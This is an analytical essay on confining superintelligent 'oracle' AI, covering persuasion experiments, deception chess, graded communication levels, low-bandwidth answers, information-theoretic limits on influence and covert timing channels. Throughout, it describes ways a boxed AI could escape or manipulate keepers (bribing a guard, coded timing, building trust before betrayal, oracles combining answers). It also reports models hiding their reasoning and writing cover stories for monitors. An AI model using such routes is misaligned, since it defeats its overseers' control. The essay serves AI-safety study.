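Giving a model information about its reader seems to add little to its influence, although the evidence is mixed. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4, and gave some of the opponents demographic information about the person they were debating. Where the human and the model were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with that information was more persuasive 64.4 per cent of the time, which the study also reports as an 81 per cent increase in odds. The confidence interval is wide, from about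 56 to 72 per cent. Hackenburg and colleagues, with a much larger sample, found that personalisation added only 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. If that estimate is right, withholding details about individual keepers would reduce a model's influence only slightly. Experiments on models trained on human writing cannot test Chalmers's more drastic proposal, which is to keep the system ignorant of human beings altogether.

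People with firmer commitments may be harder to move. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment, published in *Nature*, with more than 2,000 participants. About six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Hackenburg and colleagues found a much larger shift, 15.2 points, among people who initially disagreed on an issue, but the two experiments differ too much for a strict comparison.

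Later models could exceed all of these figures. The newest models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested date from the first half of 2025. Their best estimate is that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. But two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, so a developer trying to make a model persuasive might improve it faster than the trend in computing power suggests.

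### Chess advice from an adviser who may be lying

Participants in the persuasion experiments had no particular reason to think that the model was trying to harm them. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes a test in which the reader does. A chess player receives advice from a much stronger program, which may be friendly or may be trying to make the player lose. The player knows the odds that the adviser is hostile, but not whether it is. A hostile adviser has to find moves that look good and turn out badly later, because the player would stop listening if it recommended terrible ones.

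The proposal was to train the player and both kinds of adviser by machine learning, then find how high the chance of a friendly adviser must be before the player does better by listening. A threshold of 40 per cent would be a worse result for oracles than one of 20 per cent. The experimenters could also vary how much the adviser may say, by letting it name one move, name several, or add reasons.

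The threshold depends on g and h, the player's chances of following good and harmful advice. Let p be the chance that the adviser is friendly. If good advice gains G when followed and harmful advice costs L, listening pays when

p · g · G > (1 − p) · h · L

If G and L are equal, as they roughly are in chess, where only a game is at stake, a player with g = 0.9 and h = 0.1 should listen to an adviser who has more than a 10 per cent chance of being friendly. If the possible loss is a thousand times the possible gain, the same player should listen only when the adviser is more than 99 per cent likely to be friendly. Researchers can use chess to measure g and h, but people would still have to supply values for G and L.

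The paper also notes that suspicion makes even a friendly adviser less useful. The strongest move in a position may look bizarre to a human, and a hostile adviser can give any reassurance that a friendly one can. The friendly adviser may therefore have to recommend a weaker move that the player can understand.

People later tried a similar game with three human advisers, two of whom were lying. Zane organised the first game, described in *Deception Chess* (2023), and was the honest adviser. The player, Alex, had a rating of perhaps 800 to 900. The advisers were stronger, up to about 1,600, and the opponent was a computer program that Zane put at 1,200 to 1,300. Alex won. Under the standard rating formula, a player 400 points weaker than the opponent should score about 9 per cent, so the win is some evidence that the advice helped Alex more than it hurt. But these ratings are guesses, and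 the computer made several mistakes that also helped Alex.

Alex had no idea who was honest, and ended the game 70 per cent confident in one of the liars. Alex succeeded by judging the moves instead of the advisers and by avoiding risky positions, even when most of the advisers recommended them. Alex found it much easier to recognise a good move than to think of one. But this caution also led the group to reject one of Zane's winning suggestions as too suspicious. Luck helped too, as when Zane recommended a queen move that was a serious mistake and a liar invented a reason against it that happened to be correct. By his own account in *Deception Chess*, the same liar had planned to build up trust and betray Alex later, but the computer's position collapsed first.

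In the second game, the player was new to chess and the advisers were rated around 1,900. Short of time, the player took a piece on a liar's advice, though the honest adviser insisted it was a blunder, and soon lost. The player had misunderstood the notation several times and thought there was only one liar, so it is unclear how much the deception contributed. Still, the honest adviser could no longer explain lines of play more than a move or two deep and had to fall back on general principles, which the liars could invoke just as easily. Zane never organised a third game, and two games cannot show how g and h change as the adviser gets stronger, which is what we would most like to know about a superhuman oracle.

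### From a shifted opinion to a broken rule

A trained keeper who releases an AI breaks a promise and risks their job, unlike a survey participant who moves 16 points towards a policy. The keeper can also normally talk to colleagues first. The experiments measure a continuous shift in opinion, whereas a release is a yes-or-no decision.

Suppose that keepers rate how safe it would be to release the system, from 0 to 100, and will break the rule only above 95. A shift of 26 points would move a keeper from 10 to 36, which is a large change of mind but still far below the threshold. Repeated conversations would have a limited effect if each shift faded. If a conversation each month added 26 points and 40 per cent of the accumulated shift survived to the next one, the total would level off at 26/(1 − 0.4), or about 43 points. Daily conversations would leave less time for forgetting, but nobody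 has tested this on people with something to protect.

An average also doesn't show how easily the most persuadable keeper gives in. If each of ten keepers independently had a 5 per cent chance of giving in, and any one of them could open the box, the chance that at least one would open it is about 40 per cent. Requiring two particular keepers to agree would cut that to 0.25 per cent. But their failures might not be independent, since an argument that works on one may work on the other. One reader of datawitch's post observed that prisoners have many chances to talk their guards into releasing them and almost never succeed. This is probably the closest we have to evidence about trained keepers, and it is encouraging, but guards deal with people of roughly their own ability whose motives they understand.

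The difference between changing people's opinions and getting them to break rules matters less when the system influences decisions the keepers are supposed to make. They can choose one drug candidate over another without breaking any rule. If they are almost evenly divided between two candidates, a shift of a few points in their opinions is enough to decide which one patients get.

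## Levels of communication between full isolation and open conversation

Keepers who doubt they can resist the system's influence can restrict their communication with it. Yampolskiy proposed a graded scheme for doing this. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2024) describes the scheme as a series of levels, with higher levels placing more limits on inputs and outputs. Keepers start at a strict level and watch the system for a set time. If it seems safe, they reset it to its initial state and move to the next looser level, repeating the process until they reach the level they want.

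Keepers can control what goes into the AI and what comes out separately. If they can leave each direction open, limit it or close it, they have nine combinations. Limiting a direction means deciding in advance what may pass, such as selected documents going in or a few pages of text coming out.

| What goes in | What comes out | Use that remains | Influence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | Anything | Open conversation on any subject | Persuasion in any form, fitted to the reader |
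| Selected material | Anything | Full reports and designs on chosen subjects | The same choice of output, with less knowledge of readers |
| Nothing | Anything | New mathematics, or the full record of a simulated world | A large choice of output, but hard to aim |
| Anything | Limited answers | Brief answers on any subject | Fewer messages, each chosen with good foresight |
| Selected material | Limited answers | Brief answers to chosen questions | Fewer messages, less well aimed |
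| Nothing | Limited answers | Summary figures from a sealed simulation | Few messages, chosen almost blindly |
| Anything | Nothing | None | None yet, but the system can study people |
| Selected material | Nothing | None | None yet, and the system learns less |
| Nothing | Nothing | None | None |

Moving down the table doesn't always make the keepers safer. A system that knows nothing about people but may print a thousand pages has a huge choice of messages and little idea how any of them would affect a reader. A system that has read the whole internet but may print only one line has far fewer messages to choose from and can predict their effects much better. Which is more dangerous depends on the question, so ranking all nine combinations in a single order requires a judgement about that.

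A confined AI is useless to its keepers if it can't send anything out. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) uses the example of an AI in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and describes this as giving up the technology's enormous potential benefits.

### Why Yampolskiy settled for the middle

Yampolskiy's protocol belongs in the middle row. The keepers submit only "safe questions", which people could answer without a superintelligence, and accept only restricted answers. Asking a question requires some input and getting an answer requires some output, so limiting both without blocking either is the strictest arrangement that still allows an exchange.

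Yampolskiy thinks that long-term, secure confinement is unlikely to be possible, and hopes only to give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution. Chen and colleagues list several ways confinement could fail. Some are technical, such as a message coded in the interval between two beeps from a sound card, and perfect confinement would rule them out. Others depend on people. The system might offer a guard a cure for a relative's incurable disease in exchange for its freedom, or terrorists or robot rights activists might break in and release it. No restriction on communication would stop a break-in, and the longer the confinement lasts, the more opportunities there are for one.

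Moving a system through the levels gradually also has weaknesses. A year of observation will not expose a system that behaves well in order to get a wider channel. Resetting the system erases anything it learned at the previous level, but a system with the same preferences will probably reason its way to the same strategy again. The reset also doesn't affect the keepers, so if the system's answers at one level have made them more trusting, they will still be more trusting at the next.

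No general test can replace the waiting. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which describes boxing as unlikely to succeed, reproduces a proof that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program would harm people. If such a procedure existed, we could apply it to a program that runs a harmless program T on an input I and then does something harmful. This program would harm people only if T stops, so the procedure would reveal whether T stops on I. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program and input.

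This result is limited because it concerns arbitrary programs. Keepers have one particular program and can choose a channel so narrow that they can list everything that might come through it, so they may be able to prove something useful about that case. But they would have to prove it for their own system and questions, and could not substitute a year of watching the system behave well.

### How much fits in ten pages

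A limit on the length of an answer can still leave room for a great many possible answers. Bostrom's 2005 oracle was to print its answer on ten pages. Ten densely printed pages, at about 3,000 characters each, hold some 30,000 bits of ordinary English. That allows 2^30,000 possible answers, a number with 9,031 digits.

Nearly all of those answers would be wrong or irrelevant. But even if the keepers' question and accuracy checks settle 99 per cent of the information in the answer, the system still has 300 bits of free choice. That is equivalent to choosing one drug design from a thousand, thirty times over.

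Ten pages are also more than enough for persuasion. They can hold 25 messages of the length Hackenburg and colleagues tested, and one such message was about two-thirds as persuasive as a whole conversation. Shortening the text would make it less persuasive, but perhaps not by much at first.

Restricting the form of an answer can limit the system's influence more than restricting its length. If the keepers accept only a table of 50 numbers with three digits each, the answer carries about 500 bits, a sixtieth of the information in the ten pages. Such a table might give the predicted strength of 50 alloys, which would be useful to an engineer. The system could not use the table to flatter the engineer or argue for a particular alloy, but it could still inflate one of the figures.

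The table also leaves out the system's reasons. An explanation gives the system its best opportunity to persuade, but it also gives the keepers something to check. An engineer who reads that an alloy is strong because of its crystal structure can look for a mistake in the reasoning, while one who sees only the predicted strength has to make the alloy and test it. Giving up the explanation to limit the system's influence is reasonable for alloys, because the test is quick and conclusive, but it would be a bad exchange for an economic forecast, which the keepers could test only by waiting.

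### Keeping the system ignorant of people

Limits on input, by contrast, leave the system with the same number of possible messages but make it harder for the system to predict what each one will do. Chen and colleagues call the danger "information in-leaking". Contact with people could reveal their limited memory and changeable emotions, and access to libraries or the internet could show the system what human technology cannot detect. Even the bribe to the guard requires the system to know that guards have relatives, that relatives fall ill and that guards would break a rule to save them.

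The example of the thousand drug designs shows how much a hostile system's ignorance can reduce the risk. If the system can identify the five designs that damage fertility, it will always choose one of them. If it can only narrow the list to 50 designs that include all five, its chance of choosing a harmful one falls to 10 per cent. If it knows nothing relevant, its chance is 0.5 per cent, the same as picking at random.

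However, a friendly system needs the same knowledge to avoid the five harmful designs. It would never choose one with full knowledge, but would choose one 0.5 per cent of the time without any. Sharing the knowledge therefore lowers the chance of a harmful choice by half a percentage point if the system is friendly and raises it by 99.5 points if it is hostile. On those figures alone, keepers should withhold the knowledge unless they are at least 99.5 per cent sure that the system is friendly.

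The calculation assumes that the system could design the drug in either case, which is unrealistic if it knows nothing about human bodies. Withholding knowledge about people is a better safeguard when the question has little to do with them. Keepers who want a battery material could supply only physics and chemistry and lose little by leaving out biology and history. But a finance ministry that wants to know how a new tax would affect employment needs a system that understands how people respond to prices and how firms decide whom to hire. That understanding would also help the system predict how the ministry's officials will respond to its answer.

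Putting the system in a virtual world, as Chalmers proposed, does not avoid this problem. If the virtual world has no people in it, the system learns nothing there that would help it answer questions about ours. It would need a description of our world before it could advise anybody about it, and it would then no longer be ignorant of our world. If the virtual world contains realistic people, economies and diseases, the system can study the people and apply what it learns to its keepers.

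A virtual world is safer when nobody consults it. Chalmers suggests that superintelligent beings might run millions of simulated universes at once, leave them overnight and collect only statistics at the end. He thinks they might be able to keep unobserved simulations from posing much danger, because the greatest danger of leakage comes from simulations that someone observes. Scientists could use the statistics to study how often intelligent life evolves, but not to get an answer to a specific question from one of the inhabitants.

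It is too late to withhold knowledge of people from today's language models, because developers have already trained them on enormous quantities of human writing. A developer could try to remove the knowledge afterwards, which is called machine unlearning. According to Chen and colleagues, this is still an open research problem for large models, and existing techniques are often expensive and can make the model worse in general. Removing everything a model knows about human beings is a much larger task than removing one copyrighted book, because almost every text in its training data contains some of that knowledge. Keepers also give information back when they ask questions. A keeper who asks which of two vaccines to test first reveals that the people outside catch diseases and are unsure what to do about them.

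### Why owners would widen the channel

A graded scheme works only if people stay at the level they chose. Critics of confinement argue that they won't, because each level that allows more communication is more profitable than the last. A ten-page answer is worth more than a yes or no, and a system that can ask its customer questions is worth more still. The owners can also cite their safe record at the current level as a reason to move to the next. These critics therefore expect owners to loosen the restrictions even if the AI does nothing to persuade them.

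The owner's incentives differ from everyone else's. Suppose that widening the channel would earn a company $10 billion and add a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing the world $100 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $100 billion, ten times the gain. But a company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. Widening the channel would still make it money on average, even if its managers estimated the risk correctly and were honest about it.

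Employing people to read an oracle's answers and carry them out costs money, so that work is also a candidate for automation. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, argue that employers automate work for reasons of cost, efficiency and quality, and that it will eventually make economic sense to automate nearly all jobs. For example, an investment firm might have an employee review the trades its oracle recommends before placing them. A rival that connects its system directly to the exchange will trade within milliseconds and save a salary. The first firm can do the same by removing the employee, but its oracle will then be placing trades instead of only recommending them.

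Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the 2010 "flash crash", to which rapid automated trading contributed, as a case of machines doing harm before a supervisor could react. They also expect people to have fewer chances to intervene as systems become more autonomous. This is a problem for a keeper who reviews every answer, because the delay gives the keeper time to catch a harmful answer but also makes the AI less useful.

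Owners are also under pressure to use the system more often. If each use carries an independent risk r of serious harm, the chance of at least one such harm in n uses is

1 − (1 − r)^n

If each use carries a risk of one in a thousand, the total risk is about 10 per cent over a hundred uses and more than 99 per cent over five thousand. A research group might accept a limit of a hundred carefully chosen questions. A business that sells answers needs to sell as many as it can, and at that volume even a very small risk per answer matters.

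Competition makes restraint harder. A company that keeps its system at a strict level does not stop another company, or a government, from releasing one. The careful company also loses customers to the careless one, which may persuade its managers that their caution achieves nothing. This is a sound objection to confinement as a complete policy, but it applies to almost any precaution that one developer takes alone, including slowly working to give a system trustworthy goals. Rules that bind every developer would weaken this objection. Sotala and Yampolskiy list regulation, along with confinement and oracles, among the most promising approaches in the medium term.

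Defenders of confinement also reply that it is a first defence that takes little effort for systems of limited ability. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a practical guide, grades systems by how likely they are to escape. Level 0 is conventional software, which needs only ordinary cybersecurity. Level 1 includes programs such as genetic algorithms, which evolve solutions by trial and error and may meet a goal in a way nobody wanted. Level 2 covers advanced learning systems that deliberately try to hack their environment. The guide recommends close monitoring for levels 1 and 2 but describes little risk of a hostile escape at either. It calls indefinite confinement impossible only at level 3, which covers AI with general abilities like a human's, and even there it says people could get limited benefit from a well-secured system.

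For the less capable systems, this is a good argument. Developers want to test a new system before anyone relies on it, as *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) expects prudent teams to do, and testers usually need less from the channel than customers do, perhaps only whether the system passed. But the argument applies to a shrinking range of systems. In 2021, the guide could say that existing AI either did not try to escape or could not break out of simulations. Five years later, Anthropic's Claude models had broken into real organisations' computers during tests, although an open internet connection made that possible.

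### The pressure in 2026

The companies that build the most capable AI offered the public open conversation early on, rather than starting at strict levels and gradually loosening them. By 2026 they were also selling agents that search the web, write and run programs, and send messages for their users. Input and output are both close to unlimited, and often nobody reads what the system produces before it takes effect. This fits the prediction that owners will choose wide channels because they are profitable. Ordinary customer demand explains the choice well enough, so it is not evidence that clever systems persuaded their keepers to allow it. Nor does it show that owners abandon confinement after adopting it, since most of these products were never confined.

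The strongest systems provide a better test, because their owners have begun to consider restricting access to them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes a debate at the two companies over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Many employees no longer believe that the most powerful internal models can be released safely. Some insiders think the problem can be solved, while others say the companies should stop training new models. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

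A model kept for internal use is closed to the public but not necessarily confined, since employees may still hold open conversations with it and give it access to their computers. If they use its advice to build its successor, a few hundred employees may be more valuable targets for its influence than millions of customers. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility includes how it uses models itself. Unreleased models were behind some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download.

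According to Mills's sources, the internal models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests, and the most advanced have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a cover story for the people monitoring them. If so, watching a system at one level before moving to the next is even less reliable than it seemed, because the reasoning its keepers read to judge its safety is another output that the system may have chosen for its effect on them.

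Some people see a compromise in keeping the most powerful systems inside the companies while outsiders benefit through products for science, mathematics and business. This worked well in one recent case, when an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Mathematicians can now use the result without talking to the model. Proofs are unusually well suited to such a narrow channel because readers can check them without trusting their source. A company selling business advice this way would have to find customers willing to accept much less than the open conversation they can already buy. Some of the employees who spoke to Mills fear that executives will put profits ahead of safety.

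## Answers of one or a few bits

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed to "throttle" an oracle's output, reducing the information each answer can carry until the oracle could reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". A choice among three replies carries log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* predicts that an oracle restricted in this way would need considerably longer to manipulate its keepers, but does not say that manipulation would become impossible.

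The paper also considers a slightly wider channel, in which the oracle gives a probability to three significant figures, such as 0.273. Those digits can take 900 values, so each answer carries nearly ten bits, as much information as six three-way answers. This raises the risk from each answer, but the keepers may need fewer follow-up questions, and asking fewer questions reveals less about the people outside. The paper argues that keepers cannot know how much a question reveals, since a superintelligence would be better than they are at extracting information from it.

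### A list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke developed throttling into a fuller design, the low-bandwidth oracle. It must choose its answer from a list that its keepers have restricted to answers they know or strongly believe to be safe. In their model, the oracle gets its highest possible reward by escaping, and at least one message it could write would lead to its escape. The design doesn't reduce the reward for that message but keeps it off the list.

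Keepers who want more general answers can estimate K, the length of the shortest dangerous message, and permit anything shorter. Armstrong and O'Rourke give no method for estimating K, and it depends on the question, since a single "yes" may be dangerous if the question is whether to evacuate a city.

The reward in this design depends only on the current question. Suppose L is a list of companies, and the keepers want to know which company's shares will do best over the next week. They read the answer, act on it if they like, and wait for the week to end. The oracle then receives

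R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the final rank of the company it named. Naming the best performer earns 1 and naming the worst earns 0. An oracle that cared about its rewards over many weeks might give a series of answers that were each safe and that together led to its escape. Ending the reward with the question is meant to remove its reason to do so.

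Even one answer from a safe list can influence the outcome it predicts. Suppose company A's shares would rise by 5 per cent if the oracle said nothing, and company B's by 3 per cent. Investors follow the oracle's advice, so naming A would add 1 percentage point to A's rise, while naming B, a smaller company, would add 4 to B's. Whichever company the oracle names will therefore rise most, A by 6 per cent or B by 7. Either answer earns the full reward, so the oracle is free to name the company that would have risen most anyway or to change which one does.

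Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend "top answer preserving" questions, for which the answer that would score best if the oracle stayed silent also scores best when people can read it. Keepers could bring the shares question closer to this standard by keeping the answer secret and investing too little to affect prices.

The design can also handle questions that have no obvious test of success. If the keepers want to know which of several research projects to fund, they can fund the one the oracle names and another chosen at random from the list, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out, even if that judgement is entirely subjective. However, the keepers have to pay for a second project, and they should hide from the judges which project the oracle recommended, since knowing this may influence their verdict.

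Escape is the only harm in the model. An oracle could pick the one drug on the list with a hidden danger without escaping, so an assurance that no answer will free it does not rule out that choice. Counting the answers gives a more general limit.

### What k bits can do to a small probability

Suppose that the keepers react to each possible message in a fixed way, so that message m leads to some disaster with probability b_m. If a machine picked one of the 2^k messages at random, the probability of the disaster would be the average,

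p = (1/2^k) · Σ_m b_m

None of the terms in the sum can be larger than the whole sum, so even the worst message satisfies

max_m b_m ≤ Σ_m b_m = 2^k · p

The best-chosen k-bit message therefore makes the disaster at most 2^k times as likely as a message chosen at random. This holds however intelligent the system is, because the argument does not depend on how it chooses. The system reaches the limit only if exactly one message can lead to the disaster. If every message is equally dangerous, the system's choice does not raise the risk.

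The same calculation applies to events the keepers want. A system with k bits can make a success at most 2^k times as likely as a random message would. The table applies this limit to a disaster that a random message would cause once in a billion tries and a success that it would cause once in a million.

| Bits | Possible messages | Highest chance of the disaster | Highest chance of the success |
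|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 in a billion | 2 in a million |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1 in a million | about 1 in a thousand |
| 20 | about a million | about 1 in a thousand | no limit |
| 30 | about a billion | no limit | no limit |

With 20 bits, a helpful system could guarantee the success, while a hostile one could raise the chance of the disaster to at most about one in a thousand. More generally, if a random message would succeed with probability q, the system needs at least log₂(1/q) bits to make success certain. That many bits can raise the chance of disaster from p to p/q. A narrow channel is therefore worthwhile when a random answer is much more likely to help than to cause a disaster. If the keepers can reduce p tenfold, for example by screening the list, they can allow about 3.3 more bits at the same risk.

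The probability p is hard to estimate. It must assume that the keepers believe the random message came from the oracle, since they would probably ignore a message they knew to be random. Somebody could secretly substitute random answers, but a thousand substitutions without a disaster would show only that p was probably below 0.3 per cent. Multiplying that by 1,024 gives a number above one, so the experiment would establish nothing about a ten-bit channel. Showing that p was probably below one in a billion would take about three billion trials without a disaster.

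The keepers need to argue instead that the list is unlikely to contain a disastrous option, which is easier if the oracle did not write the list. Suppose they draw 1,024 candidates at random from a huge collection of chemical compounds, and have good reason to think that at most one in a billion compounds in the collection would be disastrous. The chance that the list contains a disastrous compound is then at most about one in a million, whatever the oracle does with the list. This reasoning fails if the oracle proposed the candidates itself, because it could have included a disastrous one.

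Thirty bits of free text are only about six characters, if the system can use any letter or a space. For messages much longer than that, the bound is useless for a one-in-a-billion disaster, so an estimate of K has to rest on what people know about persuasion.

### Averages, capacity and stolen weights

The same factor of 2^k appears in research on programs that leak secrets. Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of lecture slides, reproduces the core of a 2009 paper in which the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith proposed a new way to measure leaks. Smith began with the "vulnerability" of a secret X, which is the chance that an adversary guesses it correctly in one try:

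V(X) = max_x P[X = x]

Taking log₂(1/V) converts this chance into bits, and the result is called min-entropy. The leak is the secret's min-entropy before anyone sees the program's output, minus its min-entropy afterwards. Smith proved that if every value of the secret is equally likely and the program makes no random choices, the leak is log₂ of the number of possible outputs. For example, a program that reveals the last five bits of a 32-bit number has 32 possible outputs. It raises the chance of a correct guess 32-fold, from one in 4.3 billion to one in 134 million.

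Smith's theorem applies to an oracle when the secret is the right answer and the keepers are guessing it. The theorem then limits how useful the oracle can be. If the secret is instead the action that a hostile oracle wants the keepers to take, the same arithmetic limits how often they will take it, even if they don't know they are guessing.

Smith abandoned the usual measure, Shannon entropy, for a reason that also applies here. Shannon entropy averages over all possible outcomes, so it can hide a rare but total failure. Smith compared two programs that handle a secret number, say 64 bits long. The first prints the whole secret if it is divisible by eight, and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the last nine bits. By Shannon entropy, the first leaks about 8.2 bits and the second leaks 9, so the second looks slightly worse. But the first reveals the entire secret one time in eight,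 while the second leaves an adversary with a one in 2^55 chance of guessing it. By min-entropy, the first leaks about 61 bits and the second leaks 9.

Keepers could make the same mistake with an oracle that monitors a power station. Suppose it reports "normal" on 999 days out of a thousand and may write ten pages on the other day. It sends only about 30 bits a day on average, but it can send 30,000 on that one day. The keepers should count every message the oracle could send, including those it rarely sends.

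Influence is more complicated than guessing a secret, because some answers do more good or harm than others. Research since Smith's paper has allowed for more than a single guess. For example, *Source-level reasoning* (2024) annotates programs with "gain-expressions" that can describe many kinds of adversary.

Averaging over time can also be misleading. In *Covert Channels*, Moskowitz and Kang (1994) examined capacity, the highest rate at which a channel can carry information over the long run. They described a channel that sends its first bit in one unit of time, its second in two and its third in four, doubling the time for each further bit. Its capacity is zero because the rate, n/(2^n − 1), approaches zero as the number of bits, n, grows. Yet it delivers a four-bit message without error in 15 units of time. A channel that sent a hundred bits at once and only noise from then on would also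 have zero capacity.

Moskowitz and Kang concluded that capacity is a good measure for very long files but not for short, sensitive messages. They proposed adding a "small message criterion", which specifies the message length, accuracy and transmission time that a system's owners will tolerate. Keepers who worry about influence need such a criterion, since four bits may be enough to choose one of sixteen policies.

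AI companies can usefully limit the transfer of large files. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* described a preliminary version of "egress bandwidth controls", which restrict how fast data can leave the computers that hold a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. Because the weights are so large, a thief would have to copy them slowly or cause an unusual burst of traffic that security systems could detect and block. Anthropic called the control experimental and expected to lower the limits until a thief would find it very difficult to take the weights unnoticed, even after breaking into much of the company's network.

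If a model's weights fill one terabyte, or eight trillion bits, and data can leave at no more than one million bits per second, copying the weights would take about three months. Sending ten pages of advice, or 30,000 bits, would take 0.03 seconds. A limit that makes theft slow enough to catch therefore would not noticeably delay an answer. Anthropic thought that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. That would prevent anyone from copying them over the internet, but employees who used the model would still read what it wrote.

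### What twenty yes/no answers are worth

A system limited to a few bits can still do something worthwhile. Each yes/no answer can halve a list of options, so 20 answers can pick out one option from 1,048,576. If a laboratory can test a hundred battery materials a year and only one of a million candidates works, finding it by testing in random order would take about 5,000 years on average. An honest oracle that recognised the right one could identify it with 20 bits, saving nearly all of that time.

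Nobody has to write out such a list by hand. If a recipe has ten ingredients, each at one of four strengths, there are 4^10 recipes, again 1,048,576. Two yes/no answers fix the strength of each ingredient. The keepers won't have examined every recipe, but they may know enough about the ingredients to argue that hardly any mixture of them could be disastrous.

A short answer can identify the best option in a set that people have already defined, but it cannot add a new one, such as an eleventh ingredient, or explain why one option is better than the rest. An oracle limited to such answers could not provide much of what people hope to get from a superintelligence. It would still be useful in a good deal of ordinary science and engineering, where people can easily list the possibilities but struggle to test them all.

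As with the table of alloys, the tradeoff is best when the people confining the AI can quickly test its answers. A misleading answer about a battery will usually waste a week, but people might live with a bad economic policy for a decade before they found out it was bad.

### Safe answers that are dangerous together

The bits from separate answers add up. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of keepers who are confident that any five-bit message is safe but need a ten-bit answer. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and a second for the rest. Every answer on the list L is safe, but the pair comes from a much larger list, L × L, which nobody has checked.

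Suppose a factory asks one oracle which of 32 solvents to use and another which of 32 cleaning products to buy. Each of the 64 substances is safe by itself, but one of the 1,024 pairs gives off a poisonous gas. Choosing at random would produce the gas about once in a thousand times, but two oracles that both preferred that outcome could produce it every time.

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose finishing with the first oracle before starting the second. The keepers check the first five bits, give the first oracle its reward and shut it down. It then has nothing to gain from a dangerous message that the second oracle completes later. This works only if the keepers can check half an answer on its own. Otherwise, each oracle can contribute its part of a message that gets both oracles released.

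The halving method often produces answers of this kind. When an oracle says that the best battery material is in the first half of the list, the keepers can't confirm it without finding the best material themselves, which is what they wanted the oracle to do. They can check the result only after collecting all 20 answers, making the material and testing it, so they have to trust the first 19 answers as they receive them.

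Giving the oracle its reward promptly removes only one motive for combining answers. The keepers still receive ten bits, and an oracle that cared about something besides its reward could still use them. Cryptographers who study leaks from secret keys make a more cautious assumption. *Leakage-Resilient Cryptography from Minimal Assumptions* describes a model in which an attacker can question a source of leaks as many times as it likes and adapt each question to the earlier replies. The model limits only the total number of bits that the source releases in its lifetime.

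Keepers could also set a lifetime budget, but it would be strict. If a random series of answers would cause a disaster one time in a billion, and the keepers will accept a risk of one in a million, they can receive ten bits in total, so they would have to stop using the system for good after ten yes/no questions.

A budget this strict is necessary only if the answers can combine. When each answer can cause harm only by itself, the risks add instead of multiplying. A hundred ten-bit answers, each with a risk of at most one in a million, have a total risk of at most one in ten thousand. If all thousand bits could combine, the bound would give no protection. So it helps to put unrelated questions to separate groups of people and to keep the groups from comparing answers.

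Stopping answers from combining in one person's mind is harder. The bound assumes that the keepers' reactions are fixed, but someone who has received 50 good answers will probably follow the fifty-first with less hesitation. A system could use the first 50 to earn that trust. For a long series of questions, p therefore has to include what the keepers would do after a run of good answers, which a random series would almost never produce. The keepers could keep their reactions closer to fixed by deciding in advance how to act on each possible reply.

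### The time an answer takes

The bits that timing carries also count towards the bound. If the system can give a yes/no answer in any second of a ten-minute period, and the keepers can see the time, its choice of moment adds log₂ 600, or about 9.2, bits. The worst message could then make a disaster up to 1,200 times as likely as a random message would, instead of twice.

That figure is much too pessimistic for most readers, because someone who doesn't know a code will learn nothing from an answer that arrives after 317 seconds instead of 318. But timing can still influence people who don't know a code. Keepers may take a "no" more seriously after nine minutes than after two seconds, because they assume the system has thought harder about the question.

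The usual remedy is to report every answer at a fixed time, for example exactly ten minutes after the question. If the system has not finished by then, a simple timer can report "undetermined". The keepers should treat a crash or a blank screen as "undetermined" too, since otherwise the system could use a failure to answer as an extra message. If most answers take five seconds, though, the keepers will usually wait 120 times as long as they need to. Releasing answers at the end of each minute would be quicker, but it would let the system choose among ten release times and so send about 3.3 bits through its timing.

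Another option is to blur the signal with random noise, but this can also make a system much less useful. Moskowitz and Kang studied a database that accepts a change only if every user agrees to it. A spy among the users can send a secret signal by agreeing or refusing. The database can hide the signal by making users refuse at random, but honest changes then fail more often too, and Moskowitz and Kang warned designers against ending up with a "secure brick". By their formulas, with 15 users who each refuse 10 per cent of the time, the secret channel's capacity falls from one bit per attempt to about 0.15, and an honest user needs about five attempts to make a change. At 30 per cent, the capacity is only 0.005 bits, but the honest user needs about 210 attempts.

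They had more hope for a device they called the pump, which sits between the two sides and acknowledges messages at partly random times. It bases the delays on the receiver's recent response times, so it slows the system little when both sides work at similar speeds. An oracle's keepers rarely need such a compromise because they can usually accept a longer delay, as when they wait ten minutes for the name of a drug that will take years to develop.

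### One bit between two large plans

The bound multiplies a baseline risk, so it offers little reassurance when that risk is high. Suppose a government has two complete designs for a flood barrier, each thousands of pages long, and asks an oracle for a one-bit answer about which to build. If one of the barriers would collapse in a severe storm, a coin toss would pick it half the time, and a hostile oracle could pick it every time. That would only double the risk, as the bound allows, but it would make building the defective barrier a certainty. A question about which of two cures to adopt has the same form.

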